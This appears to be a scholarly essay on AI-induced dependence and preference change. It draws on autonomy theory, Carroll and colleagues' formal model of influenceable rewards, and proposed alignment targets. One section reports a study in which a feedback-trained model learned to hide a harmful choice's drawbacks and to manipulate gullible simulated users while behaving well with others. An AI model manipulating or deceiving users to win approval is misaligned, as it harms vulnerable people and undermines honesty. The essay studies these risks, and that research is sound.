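*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Pettit's theory to AI. It argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. This is a claim about power, and people could hate living under such a governor. Because of this domination, a preference for dependence can't make the governor's power legitimate, although the preference may not be false or foolish.

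### Ten generations with AI

Suppose AI systems have run a society's farms, hospitals and courts for ten generations. Everyone is healthy, safe and content. The systems don't punish anyone for wanting control and would hand over any decision to anyone who asked, but nobody asks. If a visitor offers people the chance to choose where to build the next town, or what work to do themselves, they sincerely decline. No living person remembers wanting to live any other way.

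It is hard to say who has been wronged. There is no cruel master, and each generation gave up a little more control willingly. People in the tenth generation can't complain that a different history would have been better for them, because other couples would have met and these particular people would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

But we can wrong people without making them unhappy. If parents never let a healthy child learn to read, and then arrange a pleasant life in which the child never needs to, they deny the child the chance to discover whether reading was worth having. If children are also owed practice in making decisions, every child in the tenth generation has suffered a similar wrong. Their parents are hard to blame, since they suffered it too. The early generations, who could still have done otherwise, bear more of the responsibility.

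A defender of this society could reply that parents don't owe their children every skill. Few parents today teach their children to skin a rabbit, and the children don't complain. Deciding seems different, because people use it to judge whether any other skill is worth learning. That makes deciding more like reading than skinning rabbits, though it doesn't prove that everyone is owed the skill.

The lack of memory doesn't affect whether people were wronged, since slavery wrongs even a child born into it who has never heard of freedom. It does make the situation less bad, because frustration is a large part of what makes captivity bad, and nobody in the tenth generation feels it. It also weakens the evidence their preference provides, because people who have known only one way of life can report that they like it but have no other to compare it with.

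### Four tests

Four questions can help decide how much weight to give a preference for dependence. The table applies them to these cases and to the earlier example of a surveyor who could run a firm but prefers to have a manager set each day's tasks.

| Question | Surveyor | Deferential wife | Contented slave of a kindly master | Tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the person accept how the preference arose? | Yes | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably |
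| Does it survive information and reflection? | Yes | Perhaps | Unclear | Yes, but they may reflect poorly |
| Could the person still live otherwise? | Yes | Depends on her money and the law | No | Not without years of learning |
| Does someone gain from it? | The employer | The husband | The master | Perhaps nobody |

The test of how a preference arose comes from the philosopher John Christman, who considers a preference authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on its history. The test works for a slave who realises that they became content after watching the master's predecessor sell everyone who complained. It works less well when the same history also shaped the person's standards. Paul Benson describes a successful college student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. If she learned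 where the idea came from, she might still see nothing wrong with it. The tenth generation might likewise look back on 290 years of handing over decisions and be grateful.

The test can also reject harmless preferences. Someone may be ashamed to discover that their love of opera began as snobbery, and still have good reason to keep listening to it. Asking earlier generations instead doesn't solve the problem, since our ancestors would have rejected many preferences we are glad to have, such as wanting to marry outside one's religion. Formal models of changing preferences require the same choice between earlier and later standards, a problem that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) traces back to Elster.

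Reflection looks like a fairer test because we ask people about the preference they have now. But Susan Babbitt argues that the deferential wife could have full information, reason perfectly, imagine every alternative vividly, and still choose to defer. Deference is part of who she thinks she is, so she would need to change her sense of herself before the alternatives could appeal to her.

The test is weaker still if people have become worse at reflecting. Suppose researchers present people with the best objections to depending on AI, and 30% of those who can follow the objections change their minds. If everyone can follow them, 70% keep their preference. If only one person in ten can, 97% keep it. The preference then looks much better supported, but only because fewer people can follow the objections. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes how people's ability to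 reflect might decline if an AI delegate pursues a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing their capacity to revise it. An AI system designed to serve people's reflective preferences would have the same difficulty telling whether a preference is well supported. Researchers could partly correct for this by testing whether people can follow and respond to objections on unrelated subjects.

Marina Oshana's account of autonomy supports asking whether people could live otherwise. She argues that autonomy requires actual power over the important matters in one's life, so a medieval serf lacked it even if he was happy with his position. The answer can depend on facts outside a person's psychology. When Hill's article appeared, American lenders could still legally refuse a married woman credit in her own name, which made it harder for a deferential wife to leave. In the tenth generation, the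 systems would let people take over, but nobody would know how to run a hospital.

A lack of alternatives doesn't always weaken a preference. A patient with kidney failure can't live without dialysis, and their wish for it deserves as much weight as any wish could. The test is more informative when somebody removed the alternatives or could easily restore them.

Asking who gains from a preference is useful because they have a motive to encourage it. The question would have raised suspicion about Fitzhugh's happy slaves, and it raises some about a company whose revenue depends on customers not learning to do without its product. But people can also gain from unobjectionable preferences, as piano teachers gain from people's wish to play the piano and the surveyor's employer gains from having a willing employee. The test also misses changes that benefit nobody, as when people drift into habits.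 It becomes more reliable if we also ask whether those who gain helped to form the preference, and whether they would lose if the person changed their mind.

The tests can each mislead for a different reason, so several bad results together are better evidence than any one alone. Combining the tests helps less with the tenth generation. They would probably accept their history, their preference survives as much reflection as they are capable of, and perhaps nobody gains from it. Only the loss of alternatives counts clearly against their preference, and the dialysis patient has lost alternatives too.

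### Every preference has causes

Someone who distrusts the tenth generation's preferences because AI shaped them should explain why their own preferences, which were also shaped by outside influences, are any better. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people construct their preferences as they go, influenced by tools, institutions and other people. For example, people often value an option more after choosing it, and the conditions they grow up in shape their values for life. Public health campaigns also shape preferences on purpose, usually with general approval.

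Farming, states and markets changed what people want long before AI. A forager might be appalled by an office worker who can't find food in the wild, takes orders from a stranger all day and hopes to be promoted. If we take that worker's contentment at face value, it is unclear why we shouldn't do the same for the tenth generation. Our dislike of dependence also has causes, including a modern culture that prizes individual freedom, so we may be biased judges of people who don't share that dislike.

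Adapting to one's options can also be sensible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own judgment on reflection distinguishes these from the rest. A pianist who isn't good enough for the concert stage and comes to love teaching has not made a mistake. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some of these changes involve an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. For instance, someone turned down for a job might start to describe the responsibility that attracted them as stress. The pianist needn't do this, since she can still think performing is wonderful.

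The best reply to the general objection is to accept that a preference is not defective just because something caused it, and to judge the process by whether it leaves people able to change their minds. Schools shape children, but they also teach them to read, which lets them read books their teachers dislike. States that taught obedience still produced rebels, and market societies produce critics of markets. The tenth generation, by contrast, produces no critics of its way of life, and would struggle to act on their criticism if it did.

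This difference is one of degree. If farming, states or markets have left us unable to reconsider a preference, that preference also has less authority than it seems to. Anyone who accepts premise 4 on these grounds has to accept this too.

### Relying on others is normal

Theories of relational autonomy reject the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that everyone is the successor of people who formed and cared for them. Jennifer Nedelsky argued that people become autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers and friends, not through isolation. On many of these theories, a preference for care and dependency can be as autonomous as a preference for self-reliance.

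Uma Narayan gives the example of the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who veil in public and live in partial seclusion. They know that this limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men, but they also value the respectability and social standing it brings. Calling them dupes would ignore that they have weighed the drawbacks. Someone who relies heavily on AI might also have weighed the drawbacks of doing so.

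This is a good argument against treating self-sufficiency as the standard, but premise 4 doesn't need that standard. Relational theories recognise that relationships can stunt people's autonomy as well as develop it. Andrea Westlund suggests looking at whether people hold themselves answerable for their commitments. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to respond to critics, even if they don't persuade her, and only she is autonomous in Westlund's sense. By the same standard, a person who lets AI manage their money can be autonomous if they can explain why and respond to objections, but not if they can only repeat that the system knows best. However, people who have fully embraced a subordinate role can often defend it fluently, and they could now ask a chatbot to write the defence.

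Whether a preference for dependence should be taken at face value depends largely on what people hand over. *When Autonomy Breaks* cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Passengers can check that record, and they still decide where to go. Their preference for being driven fits Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But Rost notes that Raz limits this to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance. The tenth generation might be able to count deaths in hospital, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the courts were fair, having never had to settle a dispute themselves.

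### The objection from paternalism

Overruling contented people for their own good is paternalism, and those who do it have often been wrong. Colonial governments, for example, claimed to know what their subjects really needed. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's account, which relies on a standard of the good life, doesn't show people all the respect they are owed. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), Khader argues that accounts which make autonomy depend on social conditions lead to perverse conclusions about paternalism. If autonomy protects people from interference, and oppressed people on those accounts lack it by definition, they lose the protection when they most need it.

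An AI system that forced people to govern themselves when they preferred to depend on AI would be making the biggest decision in their lives for them.

But we can give a preference less authority without overruling it. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers would dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. People in the tenth generation could go on living as they like, but their contentment wouldn't count as proof that the arrangement is good, or as a reason to close the last school that teaches people to run things themselves.

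The usual protections against a bad guardian also depend on people wanting to be free of one. *When Autonomy Breaks* compares a future under AI to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 until 2021, when a judge ended it after she publicly asked for it to end. People who have come to prefer having a guardian would never ask for that, even if the guardian were bad.

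The objection that intervening is paternalistic grows stronger with each generation that depends on AI. Making the tenth generation decide for itself would override the settled wishes of everyone alive. A school that gives today's children practice in making decisions overrides far less, because most of them have not yet formed a preference. It still shapes them, as any upbringing would, but a child who learns to make decisions can choose guidance later, and would find it much harder to choose independence without having learned.

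## Whose preferences an AI serves when it can change them

According to premise 5 of the opening argument, a system that serves preferences as it finds them will treat changed preferences as authoritative and may help produce them. Whether it helps produce them depends on which version of the person judges its work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, formalizes this question and compares eight answers.

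### A model of a person who can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts in steps as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world (s), the actions the system can take (a), the probability that each action leads to each new state (s′), and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores every step. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps. When the system works for a person, R represents what that person wants and never changes.

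Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by adding a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind. When the AI takes action a in world state s, the world moves to s′ and the person's state of mind to θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). A person in state θ scores that step with the reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). An AI that buys someone an opera ticket changes s, while one that teaches them to love opera changes θ.

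The variable θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them. This makes dependence harder to study, since someone may give lessons the same low score whether they no longer want to learn or have lost the skill that made the lessons useful.

When a person's preferences can change, different versions of that person may score the same event differently. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best by the scores of every possible version of the person. What the AI should do then depends on which versions' scores count.

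In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would hate this now, but after seeing them he would become a believer and want more. In another, an AI can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to go and exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more in future. Most people would probably side with the earlier Bob and the later Diana. But Carroll and colleagues give the preferences in both cases exactly the same scores, so no formula that uses only the scores can produce both judgments. To distinguish the cases, we need other facts, such as whether the AI misled the person.

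### Coaching or taking over

The same model can represent dependence. Suppose an AI helps someone with their household finances, and each month it either coaches them or takes over the work. A self-reliant person scores a month of coaching at 3 and a month of takeover at 2. After one month of takeover, the person becomes permanently dependent and scores coaching at 0 and takeover at 5. The table gives the total scores for someone who starts out self-reliant, if the AI does the same thing every month.

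| Whose scores count | 1 month: coach / take over | 2 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | 3 / 2 | 6 / 7 | 36 / 57 |
| The final person | 3 / 5 | 6 / 10 | 36 / 60 |
| The initial person | 3 / 2 | 6 / 4 | 36 / 24 |

If the person scores each month as they live through it, taking over beats coaching over any period of two months or more. The first month of taking over earns 2 points, one fewer than coaching, but every later month earns 5 instead of 3. If the person scores the whole period at the end, taking over wins even after one month, because the AI has by then changed them into someone who approves of it.

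If the initial person's scores count throughout, the AI coaches someone who starts out self-reliant but always takes over for someone who starts out dependent. For the dependent person, taking over earns 5 points a month and coaching earns none. The AI would take over even if a month of coaching could restore the person's self-reliance. If they recovered by themselves, perhaps during a long holiday without the AI, it would still use their old scores, so it would take over again on their return and make them dependent once more. This is preference lock-in, the fixing of one set of preferences so that later, legitimate changes of mind are resisted or never arise.

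Lock-in can also hurt people who started out self-reliant. Suppose someone falls seriously ill and sensibly decides to let the AI deal with the bills. An AI that follows their initial scores will keep coaching them even while they are in the hospital. Asking them again every year would help, but it would do little for the dependent person because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone whose preferences are already locked in may ask for more of the same.

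### When influence pays

An AI's objective has an influence incentive when changing a person's preferences is part of scoring well on it. Under the paper's definition, this means that every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when this happens if each moment's scores come from the person at that moment. It covers a simplified, predictable world in which the person has two possible states of mind and can never return from the second to the first. If some policy earns a higher average score once the person has changed than any policy could earn if they stayed the same, then every best policy will change the person, provided the horizon is long enough. This is because any score lost in changing the person is lost only once, while the gain comes at every later step and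 eventually exceeds the loss.

Even a very strong objection to being changed only delays the change. Suppose the self-reliant person detests losing control of their money and scores the first takeover at −97 instead of 2. Coaching now scores higher until the two policies tie at 153 points after 51 months, and taking over scores higher from then on.

The theorem assumes that every month counts equally. Many systems instead discount the future, counting each step a little less than the one before, and this can protect the person. With a score of −97 for the first takeover, a discount of 2% a month is enough to make the AI keep coaching over any horizon. With the original scores, the discount would have to be more than two-thirds a month, which is too steep for a useful financial adviser.

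The theorem also treats a 5 from the dependent person as worth more than a 3 from the self-reliant one, though the dependent person may just score more generously. In another of the paper's examples, both versions of a person would rather the AI left them alone. The first version scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the second scores them at 25 and 20. Over two steps, leaving the person alone gives a total of 10. Influencing them first and then leaving them alone gives 25, so the AI influences them even though neither version wants it to.

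Shortening the AI's planning horizon solves the problem in the coaching example, where an AI that plans only one month ahead never takes over from a self-reliant person. But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but loses readers' trust later, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Repeated retraining can also make a system act as if it planned further ahead than it does. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. The system picked only one video at a time, but Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on its results leads to the same policy as planning the whole session. Similarly, a budgeting assistant that never planned beyond the current month might learn to take over if its developer retrained it every few months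 to keep more customers.

Another remedy is to stop rewarding AI systems for influencing people. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) considers an algorithm that chooses posts to get clicks. The algorithm has an incentive to control users' opinions if posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. Designers can't do much about the first link, but they can break the second by rewarding the algorithm for predicted clicks, where the prediction ignores any change in opinion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this approach as hiding the incentive from the system.

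Hiding the incentive to change someone's preferences doesn't stop an AI from changing them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, scoring it at −10 a step, and the AI keeps him in it. The AI gains nothing from changing his preferences, but they change as a result of his becoming a poet.

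Dependence could easily arise in this way. The self-reliant person in the coaching example prefers being coached, but many capable people would rather have the free time. If they gave taking over a score of 4 instead of 2, an AI that followed their initial scores would take over from the first month, and they would become dependent even though the AI gained nothing from it.

### Eight objectives

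The table summarises the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The third column applies each one to the coaching example, using the original scores and assuming that the person starts out self-reliant and the horizon is at least two months.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Coaching example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Takes over | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
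| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Takes over | Ignores what the person wanted before |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Coaches | Locks preferences in, and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without AI | Coaches | Can't improve on how they would have changed anyway, and can still cause bad influence |
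| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Coaches | Often allows the AI to do nothing useful |
| Myopic reward | The present person, for the next step only | Coaches | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and serving that version can still turn the person into another |
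| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Either | Often allows only doing nothing |

Coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, is a form of privileged reward.

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal for avoiding the choice between versions of the person. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, meaning every version must score the AI's policy at least as high as having no AI. "Pareto" means that, among the policies that pass this test, the AI may not choose one if another is better for some version and worse for none. In four of the five examples the paper tabulates, the AI does nothing under this objective.

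In the coaching example, the test is instead too lenient, because it doesn't rule out making the person dependent. Suppose having no AI scores 1 a month for the self-reliant version of the person and 0 for the dependent one. Coaching scores 3 and 0, so it passes, with a tie for the dependent version. Taking over scores 2 and 5, so it passes as well. Neither option is better for both versions, so the second condition doesn't decide between them.

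The result also depends on how well people would manage without AI. If the self-reliant person scored having no AI at 2.5 instead of 1, taking over would fail. If the dependent person scored having no AI at 1 instead of 0, constant coaching would fail and constant taking over would pass. This second result is odd because coaching would fail due to an objection from the dependent person, who would exist only if the AI constantly took over.

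Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use, and that there may be no straightforward solution. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often, and a developer may only need one that works for a particular product. But for a general assistant that advises the same person on money, health and friendships for decades, one objective would have to work in all of those areas.

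The eight objectives also share the limitation that people can score what the AI does but can't directly score a change in themselves. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that people have preferences about how their preferences change, and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. A self-reliant person might have no strong feelings about who pays the bills this month, but care a great deal about not losing the ability to pay them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can express this only indirectly, for instance through a very low score for the first takeover. As the example with −97 shows, later gains can outweigh such a score under the real-time objective.

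### What current training resembles

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommendation systems trained by trial and error to maximise engagement over time come closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Chatbots trained on people's choices between answers are harder to classify, because the match depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the training resembles the final-reward objective, since people judge an answer after reading all of it and it may have swayed them. If each answer is a step, the training resembles the myopic objective, since it ignores the rest of the conversation. A system that first learned someone's preferences and was then trained on long simulated conversations with that person would resemble the initial-reward objective.

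These comparisons are loose, partly because the people who choose between answers are often paid annotators, not the users the chatbot will later advise. Such training rewards a system for winning over an annotator with a single answer, but not for making a user dependent over a year.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for training directly on users' conversations, drawing on their long-term history, and recommends that an AI keep learning after its release. The person the AI influences would then also be the person who scores it, as in the model. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether assistants notice that a user's preferences have changed over months of conversation, and counts relying on an outdated preference as a failure. This is sensible in the benchmark because a life event causes every change. But an assistant that followed the same rule after causing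 the change itself would be treating its own influence as the user's new instructions.

Training on users' feedback has produced manipulation in simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead.

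In another setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers made some simulated users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful impulses while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped only partly, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Other language models played the users, so the study doesn't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. It also doesn't show a model making users dependent, because the vulnerable users were that way from the start. But it suggests that if a few users become dependent, training on their approval could teach a model to treat them differently.

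Developers have also added training sources that don't depend on anyone's approval. According to *Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, training now often includes synthetic data based on written specifications or constitutions, though human feedback remains central. A constitution seems closest to the privileged-reward objective, because the developer chooses a standard that stays the same when a user's wants change. It could require an AI to protect people's ability to act for themselves, and users who had come to prefer dependence couldn't remove that instruction through their feedback. The developer could still revise the constitution, perhaps after hearing from those users.

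During training, developers score a chatbot's answers with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. In the same paper, researchers tested whether such a model favours answers that take decisions away from users. For each of 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, they generated 32 answers and had the preference model choose the best. The chosen answers took decisions away from users about as often as the answers did overall. On these prompts, the preference model neither strongly encouraged dependence nor protected against it. The test covered only single replies, so it can't show what would happen if developers trained a model on months of one user's approval.

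The stronger reading of premise 5, that the AI itself changes people's preferences, therefore fits systems trained on long-term engagement better than it fits today's chatbots. The milder reading, that the AI only acts on whatever preferences people have, fits both.

### One AI and many people

An AI that learns from its users and then advises them can end up learning its own opinions back from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this for beliefs. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting that opinion as much as one's own. Nobody accounts for the AI's opinion already containing theirs, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group settles on a false answer with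 growing confidence. With 100 people and one AI, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1.

The condition is less alarming if the AI gives less weight to each person as the group grows. If λ₁ were 1/(N − 1), so that everyone together counted as much as one adviser, the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves, as docile people, in Simon's sense, might well do.

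Qiu and colleagues also found lasting drops in the variety of what users wrote about in real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models after some new versions came out. They found increases in other cases, and a new version can change who uses a product and what for, so this is weak evidence of a loop. Their model of the loop doesn't fully apply to preferences, since there may be no correct amount of independence to want. But the double counting would be similar. An AI that had encouraged people to depend on it would find that many of them liked depending on it, and could take this as independent support for encouraging more dependence.

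Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe a whole society, with θ standing for its combined preferences, but they don't work this out. Going from one person to a population, and then to later generations, is an inference from their model.

Suppose a country's schools use one AI for all pupils, which can either coach them through their work or take over and do it for them. The schools choose the policy that adults score higher on average, using the same scores as in the household example. If all the adults are self-reliant, coaching averages 3 and taking over averages 2. If a fifth of them are dependent, coaching averages 2.4 and taking over averages 2.6, so the schools choose taking over even though four in five adults prefer coaching. The two policies tie when a sixth of adults are dependent.

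The schools in this example follow the myopic objective, and nobody plans ahead or tries to influence anyone. That objective kept a single self-reliant person self-reliant, but it fails here because one policy has to serve everybody and the dependent minority feels more strongly. If the schools counted votes instead of averaging scores, the AI would need majority support to take over the children's work. Under either rule, children whose work the AI does grow up dependent, and the next generation clearly favors having the AI do the work.

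### When everyone was born into it

In the household example, one person lives through the change and can remember life before it. Over generations, a society's preferences can change without anyone changing their mind. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that societies' values change as new generations replace older ones. The adults who scored coaching at 3 would eventually die, and the people who judged the result would have grown up with it.

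If everyone starts out dependent and dependence is permanent, the model no longer contains a disagreement. A case is normatively ambiguous only if versions of the person that could still come about would favour different policies. Here only the dependent version is left, and it scores taking over at 5 and coaching at 0. Seven of the eight objectives now recommend taking over. The exception is privileged reward, which can use the scores of a self-reliant person who no longer exists, if someone still thinks those scores are the right ones.

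That conclusion holds only if dependence is permanent, which is the example's most artificial assumption. Children are born without a preference for dependence, and a society could in principle raise them without their acquiring one. But the adults, judging by their own scores, would have no reason to do so.

There would also be no uninfluenced population left for comparison. Influence, in the paper's sense, is a departure from how people's preferences would have developed without the AI. Randomised trials can estimate this today, though the right comparison can already be unclear. Researchers who study social media feeds have compared them with newest-first feeds, random recommendations and no platform, and they disagree about which of these is neutral.

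After several generations of near-universal reliance on AI, researchers would have no suitable comparison group. People who still avoided AI would be unusual in other ways, and they would live among institutions built for its users. Earlier generations would differ in wealth, schooling, health and much else. Researchers could still see that preferences had changed, but they would struggle to show how much of the change was due to AI.

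Three of the eight objectives require this comparison. Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on how preferences would have developed without AI, and ParetoUD depends on how people would rate having no AI. These three also do the most to limit AI's influence, so the safeguards would weaken as reliance on AI grew.

ParetoUD has a worse problem than missing information, because the standard it compares policies against, having no AI, gets lower over time. If AI ran the hospitals and nobody else knew how to, switching it off would be a disaster, and people might score having no AI at −100. Almost any policy would then pass the test, including one that their self-reliant ancestors would have scored below having no AI.

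Permanently aligning AI to the first generation's preferences would avoid this difficulty, but it would lock a whole society into them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems strongly aligned to people's past preferences become increasingly misaligned as culture and circumstances change.

No developer trains a system to maximise scores over a century, so the theorem about long horizons gives no reason to expect an AI to aim to make a population dependent. Dependence would more likely be a side effect of many short-term choices, like those of the schools, but we would still have lost the comparison with people who don't depend on AI. The fox breeders in Siberia could measure the effect of selection because they also had a line they didn't select. For similar evidence about AI, some communities would have to agree to live without it before nearly everyone else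 relied on it, and their children would have to go on agreeing.

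## Proposed alignment targets that allow for preference change

None of Carroll and colleagues' eight formal objectives works in every situation. Other writers have proposed targets that rely on reflection, social norms or rules about influence. To compare these targets, suppose that 70% of adults in a country want AI to help them run their own affairs, while 30% want AI to run their affairs for them. The second group grows by one percentage point a year, mainly because young people have grown up with AI. Schools, clinics and public offices all use AI, and somebody has to decide whether it coaches people or takes over by default.

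### Following preferences or fixing them

If the target is whatever most people prefer at the time, the AI coaches for twenty years and takes over in the twenty-first, when the second group becomes a majority. The advantage of this target is that it leaves room for moral progress without anyone having to decide which changes of mind count. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, and by 2021, 94% did. An AI that followed majority preferences would have kept up with that change, but it would also follow a slide into dependence, including one that it had caused.

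An AI that kept to today's preferences would continue coaching however large the second group became. But an AI fixed to the preferences of 1958 would still be discouraging mixed marriages, and we have no good reason to think today's preferences deserve to be permanent when those of earlier decades did not. Fixing preferences also protects independence only if most people still want independence when the preferences are fixed.

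Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes the same puzzle for one person. If someone expects parenthood to change their values, it isn't clear whether their present or later values should guide the decision whether to have a child. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes combining the values of past, present and expected future selves, giving each some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, draws on this idea.

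We could weigh generations in the same way. With the scores from the household example, coaching and taking over tie when dependent people get a sixth of the weight. If every generation counts equally, one dependent generation offsets five self-reliant ones. The AI also helps determine what future generations will want, so it would partly shape the preferences used to evaluate it.

The DeepMind researchers use a mathematical model to show what an out-of-date target costs. Each person's values move towards the values that suit current circumstances, at a rate *w*. They also move towards the AI's picture of that person's values, at a rate *α*, which stands for the AI's influence. The AI updates its picture at a rate *λ*. If circumstances change steadily, people's values end up behind them by

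lag = (1/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

With the paper's default settings (*w* = 0.05, and *α* and *λ* both 0.1), the lag is 40 time steps, compared with 20 if the AI had no influence. If the AI updated a tenth as fast, the lag would be 220 steps. If it never updated, which is equivalent to fixing preferences, people's values would change only a third as fast as their circumstances, and the gap between the two would grow forever.

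People in the model don't notice the problem because they decide how much to use the AI by how well it matches them. The AI and its user can fall behind together, which the researchers call a trust trap. The lag can also spread to institutions. If institutions adapt to people's values as fast as people adapt to circumstances, then without AI influence society changes at half the pace that outside events alone would set, and with the default influence it changes at a third.

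These results favour an AI that updates quickly, but they depend on the assumption that some set of values suits each environment best. Where AI runs almost everything, being content to be looked after may suit people's circumstances best. The lag that the researchers treat as a drawback would then slow the growth of dependence. They say they make no ethical claims, and they accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

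Their remedy, adaptive alignment, has the same limitation. It weakens the AI's influence on people whenever their values no longer suit their circumstances, and it can also let the AI update its model of them faster. In the simulations, this lets people abandon obsolete values after a sudden change, but someone would have to tell a real AI which values were obsolete.

### What people would want on reflection

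In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agreed.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Knowing this doesn't settle whether to hand Fred box B, tell him where the diamond is, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. If an AI always handed him the right box, Fred would get what he wanted each time but wouldn't learn how to choose the box himself.

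In the example country, the AI would consider whether the people who want it to take over would still want this if they understood the alternatives. If they wanted it only because they underestimated their own abilities, the AI would keep coaching them. This target also allows for moral progress, which Yudkowsky listed as one of its aims. For example, an AI built with this target in 1958 might have predicted that Americans would drop their objection to interracial marriage if they knew more.

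Yudkowsky meant the extrapolation to start from existing humankind, but a developer could also repeat it for each generation. The choice matters a great deal if people who reflect mostly find reasons for what they already want, but not if reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions. For example, suppose we rate how much people value independence on a scale from 0 to 100, and reflection moves someone at 60 up to 90 and someone at 40 down to 10. If people drifted from 60 to 40 before the AI extrapolated their preferences, the result would be 10 instead of 90.

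Starting from today's people therefore looks safer. However, it would bind later generations to the hypothetical wishes of people who had died, though less rigidly than fixing today's actual preferences would. Yudkowsky treated the procedure as a first step that people's extrapolated wishes could replace, and today's people might well want their descendants to choose for themselves. But an AI that honoured this wish would have to judge whether the descendants' choice was their own, as today's people would presumably want it to be.

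The phrase about growing up further together adds another difficulty, because the AI has to assume some conditions in which people grow up. If it assumes they always have AI at hand, the extrapolation may include the drift it should correct, but leaving AI out may produce people who have little in common with anyone who will actually live.

Nobody could check most of the AI's forecast, because it describes the wishes of people who don't exist. Researchers could test small parts of it. For example, they could give a random sample of citizens good information and several weekends to discuss whether AI should run the clinics, then compare their conclusions with the forecast. This would show whether the AI can predict what present-day people conclude after a few weeks of reflection, which is much easier than predicting what they would want if they had grown up differently.

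### The norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning AI systems with the standards of their social roles, such as tutor or general assistant, instead of with preferences. Everyone with a stake in a role would negotiate its standards. The paper argues that a ranking of preferences leaves out too much, because people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and these preferences shift with time and context. It also favours many AI systems with different norms over a single system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

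In the example country, role norms would slow the drift in some areas and allow it in others. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay just because the pupil and parents would like that. A tax service can do all the work of filling in a form, because that is its job. Relying on role norms seems closer to ordinary moral judgment than applying a single rule to everything.

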